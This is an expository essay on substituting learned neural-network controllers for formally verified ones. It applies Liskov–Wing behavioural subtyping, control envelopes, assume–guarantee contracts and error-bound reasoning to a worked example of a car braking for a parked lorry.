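# Replacing Verified Controllers with Learned Ones: Behavioural Subtyping, Runtime Assurance and the Limits of Testing

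## Replacing a verified controller with a learned one

A controller is a device or program, such as a thermostat, cruise control or autopilot, that reads measurements from a physical system and computes commands to steer it. Control engineers call the physical system the plant. The plant's state is the list of numbers that, together with future commands, determines what the plant does next. For a car driving straight at a parked lorry, the speed v and the remaining gap p are enough.

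Each command changes the state, sensors measure the new state, and the controller computes its next command from that measurement, so the controller and plant form a closed loop. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) describes such a loop in Autoware, an open-source software platform for self-driving cars. One component computes steering and acceleration commands and adjusts them at every step based on the vehicle's reported position, heading and speed. Because of the loop, an engineer learns rather little from looking at commands one by one. At 10 m/s, coasting for another moment is harmless with 50 m to spare but disastrous with 5 m, and the distance to spare depends on every earlier command.

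A verified controller has a mathematical proof that the closed loop meets its safety requirement, given a model of the plant. A learned controller gets its behaviour from data or rewards. It is usually a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers (parameters) that a training program tunes. Engineers often want to replace a verified controller with a learned one, but the safety proof was about the old controller.

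### What the proof covers

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, give the usual form of such a theorem in one line:

Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)\*] Safe

Init describes the starting states, Ctrl is the controller, Plant is a set of differential equations for the physics, and Safe is the property that must hold. The star means that controller and plant take turns any number of times, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The whole formula means that if the system starts anywhere in Init, it is still safe after any number of rounds of the loop. The formula sets no time limit, so for a car the guarantee covers a trip of any length. The notation comes from differential dynamic logic, a logic for systems that mix programs with continuous motion, and engineers can build the proofs in a proof assistant called KeYmaera X.

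For the car and the lorry, Plant describes how the gap shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at the commanded rate a, with the constraints that braking never makes the car roll backwards and that at most T seconds pass before the next command. Safe is the condition that p stays above zero. Init requires a gap longer than the car's stopping distance, which excludes cases where a collision is unavoidable, such as a car doing 30 m/s one metre from the lorry.

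The proof does not show that a real car behaves like Plant, a limit that *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) notes for its own robots. Suppose the model assumes the brakes can deliver 5 m/s², but a wet road allows only 4. From 10 m/s, the car then needs 12.5 m to stop instead of the 10 m the model predicts. The theorem is still true of the model, but it does not cover this car. Ishii faced the same difficulty with Autoware, whose code is too intricate to verify directly. Ishii therefore proved safety for a simplified vehicle model, then used recordings of simulated drives to check how closely the running software kept to that model's assumptions.

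Replacing the controller does not fix this weakness, but it need not make it worse either. It changes Ctrl and leaves the other three terms of the formula unchanged.

### How a network learns to control

Engineers can obtain a learned controller by imitation. The old controller can compute a command for any state, so they can record its commands for as many states as they like and train a network to reproduce them. *Enhanced Imitation Learning of Model Predictive Control through Importance Weighting* (Izquierdo Gómez, López Gajardo and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a power converter, an electronic circuit that changes one direct-current voltage into another. The old controller there used model predictive control. At every step, it uses a model of the plant to predict the effects of many candidate command sequences, picks the sequence that scores best, carries out its first command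 and starts again. Training then reduces the average squared difference between the network's command and the old controller's.

Where the network is accurate depends on the states used to query the original controller. A uniform grid covers the whole range, but a small network then uses much of its limited capacity on states the machine rarely visits. States from simulated runs make the network accurate where the machine normally operates, though it may do badly elsewhere. As a compromise, Izquierdo Gómez and colleagues keep the uniform sample and give more weight to errors in regions where measurements from simulation or experiment cluster. This weighting is sensible for everyday performance but works against safety, because the states close to a collision are probably among the rare ones.

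Reinforcement learning needs no old controller to copy. Engineers write a scoring rule that, for example, rewards arriving sooner and penalizes jerky braking. The network issues commands, usually in a simulator, and the training program adjusts the network's parameters to make commands that lead to high total scores more likely. Feng and colleagues mention a train controller that could learn this way to balance speed, energy use and passenger comfort. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) trained cruise-control networks with proximal policy optimization, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm.

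Neither training procedure uses the proof. Both improve an average over sample states or simulated trips, while the theorem is about every run.

### Why engineers want the exchange

The most common reason for replacing a verified controller with a learned one is to reduce computation during operation. Predictive controllers solve an optimization problem at each step, and power converters often need a new command tens or hundreds of thousands of times a second. An engineer can try to solve these problems in advance and store the answers. For linear systems, this gives a list of regions of the state space with a simple formula for each. But the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of constraints, as Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) point out in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, and the list soon becomes too large for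 the memory of a small device. The size of a neural network does not depend on the number of examples used to train it.

Alsmeier and colleagues replaced a predictive controller with a neural network on a simulated chemical reactor whose state consists of four concentrations. They computed the predictive controller's command in 6,417,883 states and trained a network with three layers of 32 units to reproduce those commands. A network of that size has about 2,300 parameters. The mean time per command on the same processor fell from 20.73 to 0.59 milliseconds, about a 35-fold reduction. In aircraft collision avoidance, networks were appealing partly because they can store a complex strategy in little memory.

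Better performance is another motive, but the network is not always the source of the improvement. In *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (2025), a network kept a simulated power wrench within its limits over 40 consecutive impacts, while a simpler speed controller repeatedly broke them. The exact predictive controller that the network imitated also kept within the limits, so the better behaviour came from predictive control. The network reduced the computation enough to make predictive control practical for a hand tool. With reinforcement learning, the gain can come from the network itself, because it does not imitate an existing controller whose quality would limit its own.

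There are also inputs for which nobody can write the rules by hand. In many cars, the gap p comes from a camera. Although a rule about gaps is easy to state, it is hard to write one that turns several million pixels into a gap, at night and in rain. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, observe that safety requirements concern objects and their positions, while neural perception works on pixels and internal features. They also warn that a strong benchmark score for one model does not establish that the whole system behaves correctly. They prefer to let large models describe the scene and leave the commands to parts that engineers can check.

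### One command or several

Some verified controllers fix exactly one command for each state. A proof about such a controller does not cover any other command, even a harmless one. If the verified cruise control coasts at some gap and the network accelerates very gently, the proof does not apply to the network's command, whether or not that command is dangerous.

A control envelope is a more permissive rule that gives, for each state, the whole set of commands proved safe there. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2023), whose *CESAR* method derives envelopes automatically, describe an envelope as defining entire families of controllers. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (2025) explains that choosing one permitted command in every state gives an ordinary controller that inherits the envelope's guarantee.

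The envelope is useful in practice because one proof covers many controllers. It models only what matters for safety, so a manufacturer can tune one version for comfort and another for fuel without redoing the proof, provided that both stay inside the envelope. Teuber and colleagues use an envelope for cruise control that always allows full braking. It also allows holding speed under one condition and any other acceleration within the car's limits under a somewhat longer condition. A controller that always braked would be safe but useless as cruise control, and the envelope leaves room for a network to learn something better.

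### A car approaching an obstacle

We can now add numbers to the example of the car and the lorry. The car can brake at up to B = 5 m/s². Every T = 0.5 s, the controller issues a new acceleration command a, which is negative for braking, and the car holds it until the next command arrives. Which commands should the envelope permit?

The reasoning is that of a cautious driver: whatever the car does in the next half second, it must still be able to stop afterwards. During that half second the car covers vT + aT²/2, by the schoolbook formula for constant acceleration. Its speed at the end is v + aT. If it then brakes as hard as it can, it loses B metres per second every second, needs (v + aT)/B seconds to stop, and travels at half its initial speed on average, which makes (v + aT)²/(2B) metres. The envelope permits the command a if the gap exceeds the sum:

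p > vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2B)

The train models in Kabra et al. and Feng et al. use the same expression, with the end of the permitted track in place of the lorry. At v = 10 m/s, this expression gives the following thresholds.

| Command | Distance in 0.5 s | Speed afterwards | Stopping distance from there | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full braking, −5 m/s² | 4.375 m | 7.5 m/s | 5.625 m | 10 m |
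| Coasting, 0 m/s² | 5 m | 10 m/s | 10 m | 15 m |
| Accelerating, +2 m/s² | 5.25 m | 11 m/s | 12.1 m | 17.35 m |

With a gap of 12 m, the car may not coast or accelerate, but it can brake at less than full force, as long as it brakes harder than about 2.85 m/s². With a gap of 20 m, all three commands in the table are allowed. Much of the caution comes from the long control step of half a second. Autoware's default step is 0.03 s, and with that step coasting at 10 m/s would need a gap of 10.3 m instead of 15 m.

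Checking only the next half second protects the car for the rest of the trip because each permitted command leaves it with another safe command. When a = −B, the formula reduces to v²/(2B), the stopping distance, so full braking is permitted whenever the gap exceeds that distance. Any permitted command leaves the car, half a second later, with a gap that still exceeds its stopping distance, and the same argument then applies to the next command. The proof guarantees only that a safe command is always available, and the choice may shrink. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s with 20 m to go and accelerates at 2 m/s². Half a second later it is doing 11 m/s with 14.75 m left. Coasting would now need 17.6 m, so the safe commands have narrowed to braking at about 2.45 m/s² or harder.

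The formula fails in one case, at very low speeds. If v + aT is negative, the car stops before the half second is over, but the formula calculates its motion as if it had begun to reverse. A car moving at 0.5 m/s that brakes at 2 m/s² rolls 6.25 cm before it stops. The formula gives a required gap of only 2.5 cm, which would allow the car to hit a lorry 4 cm away. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* therefore uses a separate rule for commands that bring the vehicle to rest within the step, requiring the gap to exceed v²/(2|a|). Ishii's model excludes commands that make v + aT negative. None of the three commands in the table is close to this case.

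At 10 m/s and a gap of 15.1 m, a verified controller that coasts is inside the envelope by 10 cm. A network that imitates it with an error of 0.2 m/s², which is small by most standards, needs 15.23 m and is outside. With a gap of 20 m, the same error would not matter. How accurately a network copies a verified controller is therefore a poor guide to whether it is safe, so its safety has to be established another way. Barbara Liskov and Jeannette Wing gave software engineers rules for when one component may replace another without invalidating what has been proved. A manufacturer can also keep a trusted controller ready to take over, as in the Simplex architecture. Teuber and colleagues ask whether the safety proof for their cruise control still holds if a given network takes the place of the envelope, and the same question applies to any such replacement.

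## The Liskov–Wing subtype rules, restated for controllers

Liskov and Wing wrote their rules for object-oriented programs, which keep data in objects. An object's type determines the values it can hold and the methods, or operations, that other code uses to read or change it. A programmer can declare one type a subtype of another (the supertype), and its objects can then be used in code written for the supertype. A compiler checks only that the methods exist and that their inputs and outputs have suitable types, which is a weak check. For example, a stack returns its newest item first and a queue returns its oldest, but both can have put and get methods with identical inputs and outputs. A compiler could therefore accept either in place of the other, even though code written for a stack would go wrong with a queue.

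*A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping* (Liskov and Wing, 1994) proposed a stronger test, the Subtype Requirement. Any property φ that can be proved about all objects of type T must also be true of all objects of any subtype S. Programmers know this idea as the Liskov substitution principle. The proof relies on the type's specification, which describes what its methods require and do, and not on the code that implements it.

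For a controller, φ is the safety of the closed loop, and the safety proof takes the place of the client, the program that uses the object. Liskov and Wing's requirement covers safety properties (nothing bad ever happens) but not liveness properties (something good eventually happens), so a controller that never let the car move could pass every rule below.

### Stacks and bags

Liskov and Wing's main example is a bag, an unordered collection of integers with a maximum size. Its value is a pair (elems, bound). The method put adds an integer, with the precondition that the bag holds fewer elements than its bound. The method get removes an element and returns it, with the precondition that the bag is not empty. The postcondition of get does not specify which element it returns.

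A stack keeps its integers in order, so its value is a pair (items, limit), where items is a sequence. Its push method corresponds to the bag's put, and its pop method corresponds to get, except that pop always returns the last item. The stack also has a method swap_top, which replaces the top item and has no counterpart in the bag.

The two specifications describe different kinds of value, so Liskov and Wing use an abstraction function, A, to translate between them. A turns a stack into a bag by discarding the order of its elements. Stacks holding 3, 7, 3 and 7, 3, 3, each with limit 10, both become the bag with two 3s, one 7 and bound 10. Many stacks may translate to the same bag, but every legal stack must have exactly one translation.

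Let s be a value of the new type, s′ its value after a method call, and t any later value. The main rules are then four implications:

- Invariant rule: invariant_new(s) ⇒ invariant_old(A(s))
- Precondition rule: pre_old(A(s)) ⇒ pre_new(s)
- Postcondition rule: post_new(s, s′) ⇒ post_old(A(s), A(s′))
- Constraint rule: constraint_new(s, t) ⇒ constraint_old(A(s), A(t))

The precondition rule is the only one that requires the old condition to imply the new one. The calling code was written to meet the old precondition, so the replacement must accept every case the old controller accepted. Callers may also rely on the other conditions, so the replacement must guarantee at least as much.

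The stack passes. Whenever the bag has room for another element, so does the stack, because A preserves both the number of elements and the limit. The stack returns its last item, which is one of the elements the bag's get could return.

Two further rules cover the form of a call. The signature rule requires a method to accept every type of argument the original accepted and to return the original's result type or a subtype of it. The exception rule allows a method to signal only failures that the original could signal, because the calling code has no instructions for handling any others.

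### Why swap_top needs a rule about history

The precondition and postcondition rules compare matching methods, so they do not apply to swap_top. That gap would be harmless if only one program used the stack and treated it as a bag, because it would never call swap_top. But Liskov and Wing were working on Thor, a database whose users share objects. Suppose one user sets up a directory of bags and another puts a stack in it. When the second user calls swap_top, the first finds that the stack's contents have changed between two calls.

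Liskov and Wing add a history constraint to the specification so that the first user knows what is still certain. The constraint is a property that relates any earlier state to any later one. For bags, the constraint is that the bound never changes. The swap_top method changes an item but not the bound, so it satisfies the constraint. A method that changed the bound would violate it, even if put and get still worked as specified.

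Bertrand Meyer and Pierre America had already published similar rules for preconditions and postconditions. The slides *Support for Supertype Abstraction in JML* credit America with the first soundness proof for reasoning based on behavioural subtyping. Liskov and Wing point out that neither dealt with extra methods that change an object, or with the object's history. Meyer's and America's rules would let a set that allows deletions replace a set that only grows.

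A history property can also fail without any extra method. Liskov and Wing imagine a window on a screen whose move method accepts only vectors pointing north-east. A user who reads that specification may conclude that the window never moves back. A replacement window whose move method accepts any vector can move south-west. It still passes the precondition and postcondition rules, because it accepts every vector the original did and shifts the window by the given vector as before. Users may therefore rely on a history property only if it follows from the written constraint. If the constraint includes "only north-east", the replacement fails the constraint rule.

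The 1994 paper also gives a definition without explicit constraints, in which a programmer explains each extra method as a sequence of old ones. For swap_top, the explanation is a pop followed by a push. This definition requires the old and new preconditions to be equal, which excludes the second window. *Behavioral Subtyping Using Invariants and Constraints* (Liskov and Wing, 1999) keeps only the definition with constraints.

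### From objects to control loops

A controller has one main method, which computes the next command. Liskov and Wing's objects change only when someone calls a method, but a car's gap and speed keep changing between calls. So it works better to treat the whole closed loop as the object and one round of the loop as the method call.

In the old contract for the car approaching the parked lorry, the precondition is that the gap exceeds the stopping distance, p > v²/(2B). The postcondition is that the command lies in the control envelope. The invariant is that the gap exceeds the stopping distance at the start of every round. The proof also treats B, the braking power, as a constant, which gives a history constraint much like the one on the bag's bound.

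| Rule | What the learned controller must satisfy | Example at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction function | Its inputs and memory translate into the state variables of the old contract | Recent camera images determine one gap and one speed |
| Invariant | Every legal state of the new loop translates into a legal state of the old one | The gap is more than 10 m |
| Signature | It accepts the inputs the loop supplies and returns the expected kind of command | It returns an acceleration within the car's limits, not a brake pressure |
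| Exception | It signals no new kind of failure | It never withholds a command, unless the loop already has a way to handle that |
| Precondition | It works wherever the old contract applied | It handles every gap above 10 m |
| Postcondition | It issues only commands that the old contract allowed | With a gap of 12 m, it brakes harder than about 2.85 m/s² |
| History constraint | Its state changes only in ways that the old contract allowed | It uses B = 5 m/s² for the whole trip |

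If the network receives p and v directly, the abstraction function is simple. With a camera it can be the hardest part, because it must assign one gap to each combination of image and memory. If gaps of 14 m and 16 m produce the same image in fog, no function can recover the right gap. Liskov and Wing mention that Gary Leavens had used relations, which are more general than functions, for a similar purpose. A relation could link the foggy image to every gap compatible with it, and the network's command would have to be safe for all of them. At 10 m/s, coasting needs a gap of 15 m, so the network would have to brake at slightly more than 0.9 m/s², enough for a gap of 14 m, even when the lorry is 16 m away.

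The exception rule excludes a network that returns no command when an image looks unfamiliar, even though that design sounds cautious. The old controller always returned a command, so the old loop has no way to handle a missing one. To use such a network, the engineer has to add a component that takes over when there is no command, then prove that the enlarged loop is safe.

The postcondition rule shows why an envelope makes a better starting point than a single formula. A stack can replace a bag because the bag's get method may return any element. In Liskov and Wing's elephant example, albino elephants and blue "royal" elephants are subtypes if the specification of an elephant allows grey, white and blue, but not if it allows only grey. Whoever writes the supertype has to foresee the variation, so an engineer who expects to install a network later should prove the envelope safe and leave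 the choice among its commands open.

A network that keeps learning on the road has an extra method, "update the weights", which is the controller's version of swap_top. The old loop never calls this method but is affected by it. The same is true of a controller that estimates braking power as it drives. Suppose it raises B from 5 to 6 m/s² after a few good stops. At 10 m/s, it now calculates a stopping distance of 8.3 m and treats a gap of 9 m as safe. If the brakes deliver only 5 m/s², the car needs 10 m. Each command may be correct for the current value of B even though the update breaks the history constraint. Engineers can prevent this particular problem by freezing the weights and settings before the trip.

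### What a failed rule means

Leavens and Naumann (2015), in *Behavioral Subtyping, Specification Inheritance, And Modular Reasoning*, proved for a sequential, Java-like language that behavioural subtyping is necessary and sufficient for reasoning from the supertype's specification. Sufficiency is the more useful direction for an engineer, because it means that conclusions drawn from the old specification also hold for the replacement.

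The subtype rules are necessary if reasoning from the old specification is to remain sound for every possible client. If a subtype breaks that specification, such reasoning will give a false conclusion about some program, but perhaps not about the one at hand. Suppose the old contract limits acceleration for the passengers' comfort, and the collision proof never uses that limit. A network that exceeds the limit is not a behavioural subtype, but the proof that the car avoids the lorry still holds. It is therefore worth checking which parts of the contract the safety proof uses before rejecting a network that fails a rule.

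### Assume–guarantee contracts

Engineers who build control systems from several components often use assume–guarantee contracts. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) gives each component a contract that lists its input variables, its output variables, an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee. The paper applies these contracts to a small ground rover. When the battery runs low, a planning component sends the rover back to the last power station it visited. The proof that the rover never runs out of power assumes that the return trip will use no more energy than the rover has spent since leaving that station, and the navigation component guarantees this.

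The argument relies on the rule that if one component guarantees q whenever p holds, and another guarantees p unconditionally, then the two running together guarantee q. If an engineer replaces the navigation component with a network that returns faster but uses more energy, the proof loses the premise that navigation guarantees p, even though the planner has not changed.

To decide when a component with a new contract may replace one with an old contract, a general definition of refinement is useful. Leavens and Naumann, in *An Illustrated Guide to the Model Theory of Supertype Abstraction*, define it through implementations: one specification refines another if every correct implementation of the first is also a correct implementation of the second. If the old contract has assumption A and guarantee G, and the new one has A′ and G′, two implications are enough:

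A ⇒ A′ and G′ ⇒ G

Any component that meets the new contract also meets the old one, because the new contract has a weaker assumption and a stronger guarantee. If the component's surroundings satisfy A, they also satisfy A′ by the first implication, so the component ensures G′. G then holds by the second implication, as the old contract requires.

These implications have the same form as the precondition and postcondition rules, but a precondition concerns only the moment of the call, while an assumption can also cover what happens afterwards, for instance that the brakes will deliver at least 5 m/s². Suppose an engineer trains a network in a simulator with stronger brakes, and the network's guarantee depends on 6 m/s². Even if the network accepts every gap and speed that the old controller accepted, its contract does not refine the old one, because a car with 5 m/s² brakes satisfies the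 old assumption but violates the new one. Such contracts suit controllers because much of a safety proof depends on the plant.

Subtyping works better when the new component represents the world differently, because it has an abstraction function to relate the two representations. The implications above have no such function and compare statements about the same variables. Liskov and Wing also state history constraints separately, while Phan and colleagues write contracts for a single time step and derive invariants for the whole run by induction. They note that auxiliary variables can turn any safety property into an invariant. For the car, an engineer could store the initial value of B in an extra variable and require that B always equal it, which turns the history constraint into a property of single states.

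### A more permissive postcondition rule

The strict postcondition rule applies everywhere, even in states where the old controller had no obligations. Toth, in *Behavioral subtyping through typed assertions*, compares it with a version from a 2001 book by Liskov:

pre_old and post_new ⇒ post_old

Under this version, the new postcondition has to imply the old one only where the old precondition held. The reason given in the passage Toth quotes is that calling code depends on the postcondition only if its call satisfied the precondition. Otherwise the method may do anything. Leavens and Naumann derive the same condition from their definition of refinement. They prove that a new specification refines an old one exactly when it meets the old one's obligations in every state the old precondition covers. The strict rule therefore rejects some harmless replacements, but Liskov and Wing still use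 it in their 1999 paper.

The difference matters for neural networks because a network returns a number for any input of the right size. At 10 m/s, the car needs 10 m to stop under full braking, so at a gap of 8 m the envelope formula permits no command. If the network's specification covers every gap and speed, any command it returns at 8 m breaks the old postcondition. No network specified this way can pass the strict rule. Under the permissive rule, the engineer has to check only gaps above 10 m at that speed.

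The result also depends on how the envelope is written. The cruise-control envelope of Teuber and colleagues always allows full braking, so a network could pass the strict rule if it brakes fully in every hopeless state. The permissive rule places no requirement on the network in those states. That is enough for the proof, because the loop in the model never reaches them, but on a real road an obstacle can appear 8 m ahead without warning.

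### A network comes without a specification

The Liskov–Wing rules compare two specifications. Whether code meets its own specification is a separate question, which Leavens and Naumann call satisfaction. A programmer who builds a stack writes a specification and then code to match it, but training a network produces only weights, so there seems to be nothing to compare with the old controller's specification.

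One reply is to use the network's own formula as its specification. Let N(p, v) be the command that the weights produce for gap p and speed v. The new postcondition is simply a = N(p, v), which the network satisfies by definition. The permissive postcondition rule then reads:

for every p and v with p > v²/(2B), the command N(p, v) lies in the envelope

This is the same as checking the weights directly against the old specification. The rules still determine what an engineer has to prove, but the proof is no longer easy. Liskov and Wing expected most subtype proofs to be trivial and thought programmers could usually do them by inspection. That was reasonable when both specifications were a few lines long. A network's formula can have thousands of parameters, so an engineer needs software to check it.

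An engineer can also write a short specification between the network and the old contract. At 10 m/s, it might require full braking when the gap is below 20 m and allow at most 2 m/s² of acceleration when the gap is larger. A hand calculation shows that this specification refines the envelope, since full braking is safe at gaps above 10 m and accelerating at 2 m/s² is safe above 17.35 m. The engineer then has to use software to show that the network's weights satisfy the short specification. The engineer repeats only the software check after retraining the network, and only the hand calculation after a change to the old contract.

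Some programming tools automatically attach the old contract to every replacement, but this does not make the code meet the contract. Eiffel joins the old and new preconditions with "or" and the postconditions with "and", so the combined contract obeys the strict rules whatever the programmer wrote. The Java Modeling Language (JML), a notation for specifying Java programs, makes subtypes inherit method specifications, invariants and history constraints, as JML's *Specification Inheritance* explains. Toth warns that in Eiffel's scheme a method may run because an inherited precondition holds, although its own is false. A network that works only above 12 m could inherit a precondition of 10 m, and the loop would then use it at 11 m.

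### Properties that nobody wrote down

Engineers may also rely on behaviour of the old controller that its contract never mentioned. In an example from Leavens and Naumann, a type represents an interval of integers, and its pick method must return some number in the interval. One implementation always returns the lowest, so for the interval from 5 to 7 it returns 5. A client that counts on getting 5 works until someone substitutes an implementation that cycles through the interval and returns 6 first. Both implementations are correct, because the specification doesn't say which number in the interval pick must return.

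The gap of 8 m is such a case for the car. Suppose the verified controller brakes fully whenever it finds no permitted command. If an obstacle appears 8 m ahead while the car is travelling at 10 m/s, the car hits it at about 4.5 m/s. If a network coasts instead, the car hits it at 10 m/s. The contract does not cover this situation, so the network can be a valid replacement under the permissive rule and still make the collision far worse. A milder example is that the contract does not require smoothness. At a gap of 20 m the envelope allows both full braking and accelerating at 2 m/s², so a network can switch between the two every half second without violating it.

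Old tests can help find these properties. In *A better explanation of the Liskov Substitution Principle*, Wayne restates the principle to say that the replacement must pass all of the original's black-box tests, which use only its public methods. If the old test suite includes an obstacle at 8 m and requires hard braking, the coasting network fails, and the engineers learn that they had been relying on more than the contract. Wayne notes that passing the tests doesn't rule out a failing test that nobody thought to write.

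Once engineers have found such a property, they can add it to the contract before training the replacement. For the car, they could extend the precondition to gaps below the stopping distance and require full braking there. Every addition excludes some networks, including some that would drive better than the old controller. If the contract specified everything the old controller did, only an exact copy would satisfy it.

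## Preconditions: accepting every situation the old controller accepted

The precondition rule is easy to break without noticing, because a replacement can work well until someone uses it in a situation that only the old component could handle. Liskov and Wing give the example of 32-bit integers, which are not a subtype of 64-bit integers. Both types support addition and multiplication, and they agree on small numbers. But a signed 32-bit integer cannot exceed 2,147,483,647, so some sums that work with 64 bits fail with 32, and a programmer who tests only small sums will not see the difference.

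A neural network's limits can be even harder to see. Suppose engineers train one to estimate a car's stopping distance from its speed, using speeds up to 20 m/s. With brakes that decelerate the car at 5 m/s², the right answer is v²/10, or 40 m at 20 m/s. Many common networks compute functions made of straight pieces, and the last piece continues far beyond the training data. If that piece has the slope of the true curve at 20 m/s, the network returns 80 m at 30 m/s. The car needs 90 m, but the output doesn't show that 80 m is an extrapolation.

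### Defined, in the domain, correct

"The network accepts this input" can mean merely that the network returns an output of the right form. It can also mean that the input comes from conditions in which the designers meant the network to work, or that the output has the property the contract promises.

The intended conditions are usually called the operational design domain. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, defines it as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system is specifically designed to function. These can include limits on weather, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or roadway characteristics. Suppose the network in the car is designed for dry roads in daylight at up to 20 m/s, while the old controller worked up to 30 m/s.

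| Situation | Network returns a command | Inside its domain | Old envelope permits the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s, gap 20 m, network accelerates at 2 m/s² | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10 m/s, gap 12 m, network coasts | Yes | Yes | No |
| 25 m/s, gap 70 m, network brakes fully | Yes | No | Yes |
| A sensor fails and the input is missing | No | No | No command to judge |

At 25 m/s the car needs 62.5 m to stop, so the old contract covers a gap of 70 m. The network happens to behave correctly at that distance, but its designers never promised that it would.

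The way the engineer writes the network's specification determines which rule reveals the mismatch. If the specification has no precondition, because the network always returns something, the precondition rule holds trivially. The postcondition rule then requires the engineer to prove that the network behaves well at 25 m/s. If the specification restricts the network's use to speeds up to 20 m/s, the precondition rule fails immediately. The second specification is more useful because the mismatch is visible before anyone starts a difficult proof.

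### When the state is a few numbers

With gap and speed as the only inputs, the old precondition is the region of a graph where the speed v is from 0 to 30 m/s and the gap is above v²/10 m. The engineers can draw the network's intended region on the same graph, for example speeds up to 20 m/s and gaps up to 100 m, and look for points in the old region that are outside the network's. At every step, a program in the car can use a few comparisons to check whether the current speed and gap fall at such a point.

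Part of the mismatch is easy to repair. If the gap is 300 m, the loop can give the network 100 m instead. Any command that is safe with 100 m to spare is also safe with 300 m, so the substitution may slow the car but doesn't make it less safe. The same method doesn't work for speed. If the loop entered 20 m/s when the car was travelling at 25 m/s, the network would allow for a stopping distance of 40 m when the car needs 62.5 m. The engineers would have to train the network on higher speeds or lower the car's speed limit, which would change what the car can do for its owner.

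### When the input is an image

A natural precondition for an aircraft that taxis by camera is "the image shows the runway". A pilot can judge this at a glance, but nobody can write it as a formula over pixels. Listing every acceptable image is also infeasible, because a greyscale image with a million pixels and 256 brightness levels has 256^1,000,000 possible values. An engineer could train a second network to recognize runways, but that network would need a precondition too.

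The abstraction function, which should translate each image into a position, has the same problem. Liskov and Wing require it to cover every legal value of the new type, though it may be undefined on illegal values. That exemption helps only if engineers can define the legal images. They could describe them, for instance, as those that a clean camera takes at this airfield in acceptable weather, but that description has no formula over pixels either. Engineers can sample the abstraction function by surveying the aircraft's position each time the camera takes a picture, but they cannot write the function down, so they have nothing exact to put into the four implications of the subtype rules.

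Checking the operational design domain can run into the same problem. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, shows its domain in Northern California as a shaded area on a map, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved an expansion of it in November 2025. A car can easily check its position against a map. But a domain can also exclude some road conditions, such as flooded lanes, and the map won't show a flood that began ten minutes ago. The car then has to rely on its perception to check whether it is in conditions where its perception should work.

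### Bounding the error instead

One way around the missing formula is to leave the image out of the proof and assume that the estimated state equals the true state plus an error of limited size, as Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) do in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. In one of their test cases, an aircraft taxis at 5 m/s while a neural network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how far its heading is off.

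Under this assumption, the camera, the network and the controller become a single function of the true state and the error. The method treats the error as an opponent's move and computes, for each starting state, the smallest margin from failure that any permitted sequence of errors and disturbances could produce before a fixed time limit. If the margin is positive, the aircraft is safe until that limit. For simple controllers the calculation can be exact, and when safety fails it also gives the sequence of errors responsible, which engineers can compare with the errors their camera actually makes.

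If the controller is a neural network, a verification tool first computes a range containing every command the network could give for any estimate within the error bound. The analysis then lets the opponent pick any command in that range. This method can reject a safe controller, but it can't approve an unsafe one as long as the real errors stay within the bound.

Lin and colleagues argue that the assumption loses no generality, because engineers can always choose a bound large enough to contain every error that occurs. That is true mathematically, but a large bound may leave nothing to certify. In the car example, the bound causes fairly little trouble. If the gap estimate can be wrong by 1 m either way, the controller subtracts 1 m from it, so at 10 m/s the car coasts only when the estimate exceeds 16 m instead of 15 m. Full braking is still available when the estimate is too small to permit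 anything else.

The aircraft has no such command, because the correct steering direction depends on which side of the centreline it is on. If the estimate can be off by 3 m, an aircraft 2 m to the left may get an estimate of 1 m to the right and steer further left. Lin and colleagues note a similar limit in one version of control barrier functions, which certify safety by a condition on the command in each state. When the error bound is too large, there may be no function that satisfies the strengthened condition.

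Zheng and colleagues point to conformal methods as a way to derive the bound from recorded errors. Suppose engineers collect 999 images for which they know the true gap, and rank the errors by size. If a new image comes from the same conditions, its error is equally likely to take any place in the combined ranking of 1,000. The chance that it exceeds the tenth-largest recorded error is therefore at most 1%.

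Engineers can set the error bound separately for different states, so that a large error at 80 m does not make the car overly cautious at 15 m. But the proof needs a stronger guarantee than a 1% chance of exceeding the bound. A controller that decides every half second makes 7,200 decisions an hour, and about 72 of them could involve an error outside the bound. The 1% figure also no longer holds in new conditions.

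Zheng and colleagues propose writing these conditions into an assume–guarantee contract for perception. The assumptions would cover, for example, sensor quality, weather, delays and the operational design domain. The expected properties would include permitted outputs, consistency over time, response times and some measure of uncertainty. When a component reports a pedestrian, it should also supply the evidence, the place and time for which the report is valid, and the conditions in which such reports are reliable. Zheng and colleagues stress that such a contract documents what engineers expect but does not itself guarantee it.

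### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If the engineer can't define the legal images, a program might at least detect when an image is unlike the training data. The simplest detectors raise an alarm when a classifier's confidence is low. Others measure how far the network's internal features for a new image are from those for the training images, or train several networks and measure how much their answers differ. All of them give the image a score, and engineers choose the threshold at which the system treats an image as unfamiliar.

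A classifier's confidence is a poor way to detect inputs that are very different from its training data. Suppose a classifier computes the probability of a clear road from a single input x as 1/(1 + e^(−2x)), and every training input lay between −1 and 1. At x = 1 the probability is 88%. At x = 10, far outside the training data, it is above 99.9999%. The probability depends only on which side of the decision boundary the input lies and how far away it is, so it doesn't measure whether the training data contained anything similar.

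Engineers can limit false alarms with the same ranking argument used for errors. If they set the threshold at the tenth-highest score among 999 familiar images, a new familiar image has at most a 1% chance of exceeding it. With a decision every half second, that still allows about 72 false alarms an hour. To guarantee no more than one in 100 hours on average, they would need at least 719,999 familiar images and would have to set the threshold at the highest score.

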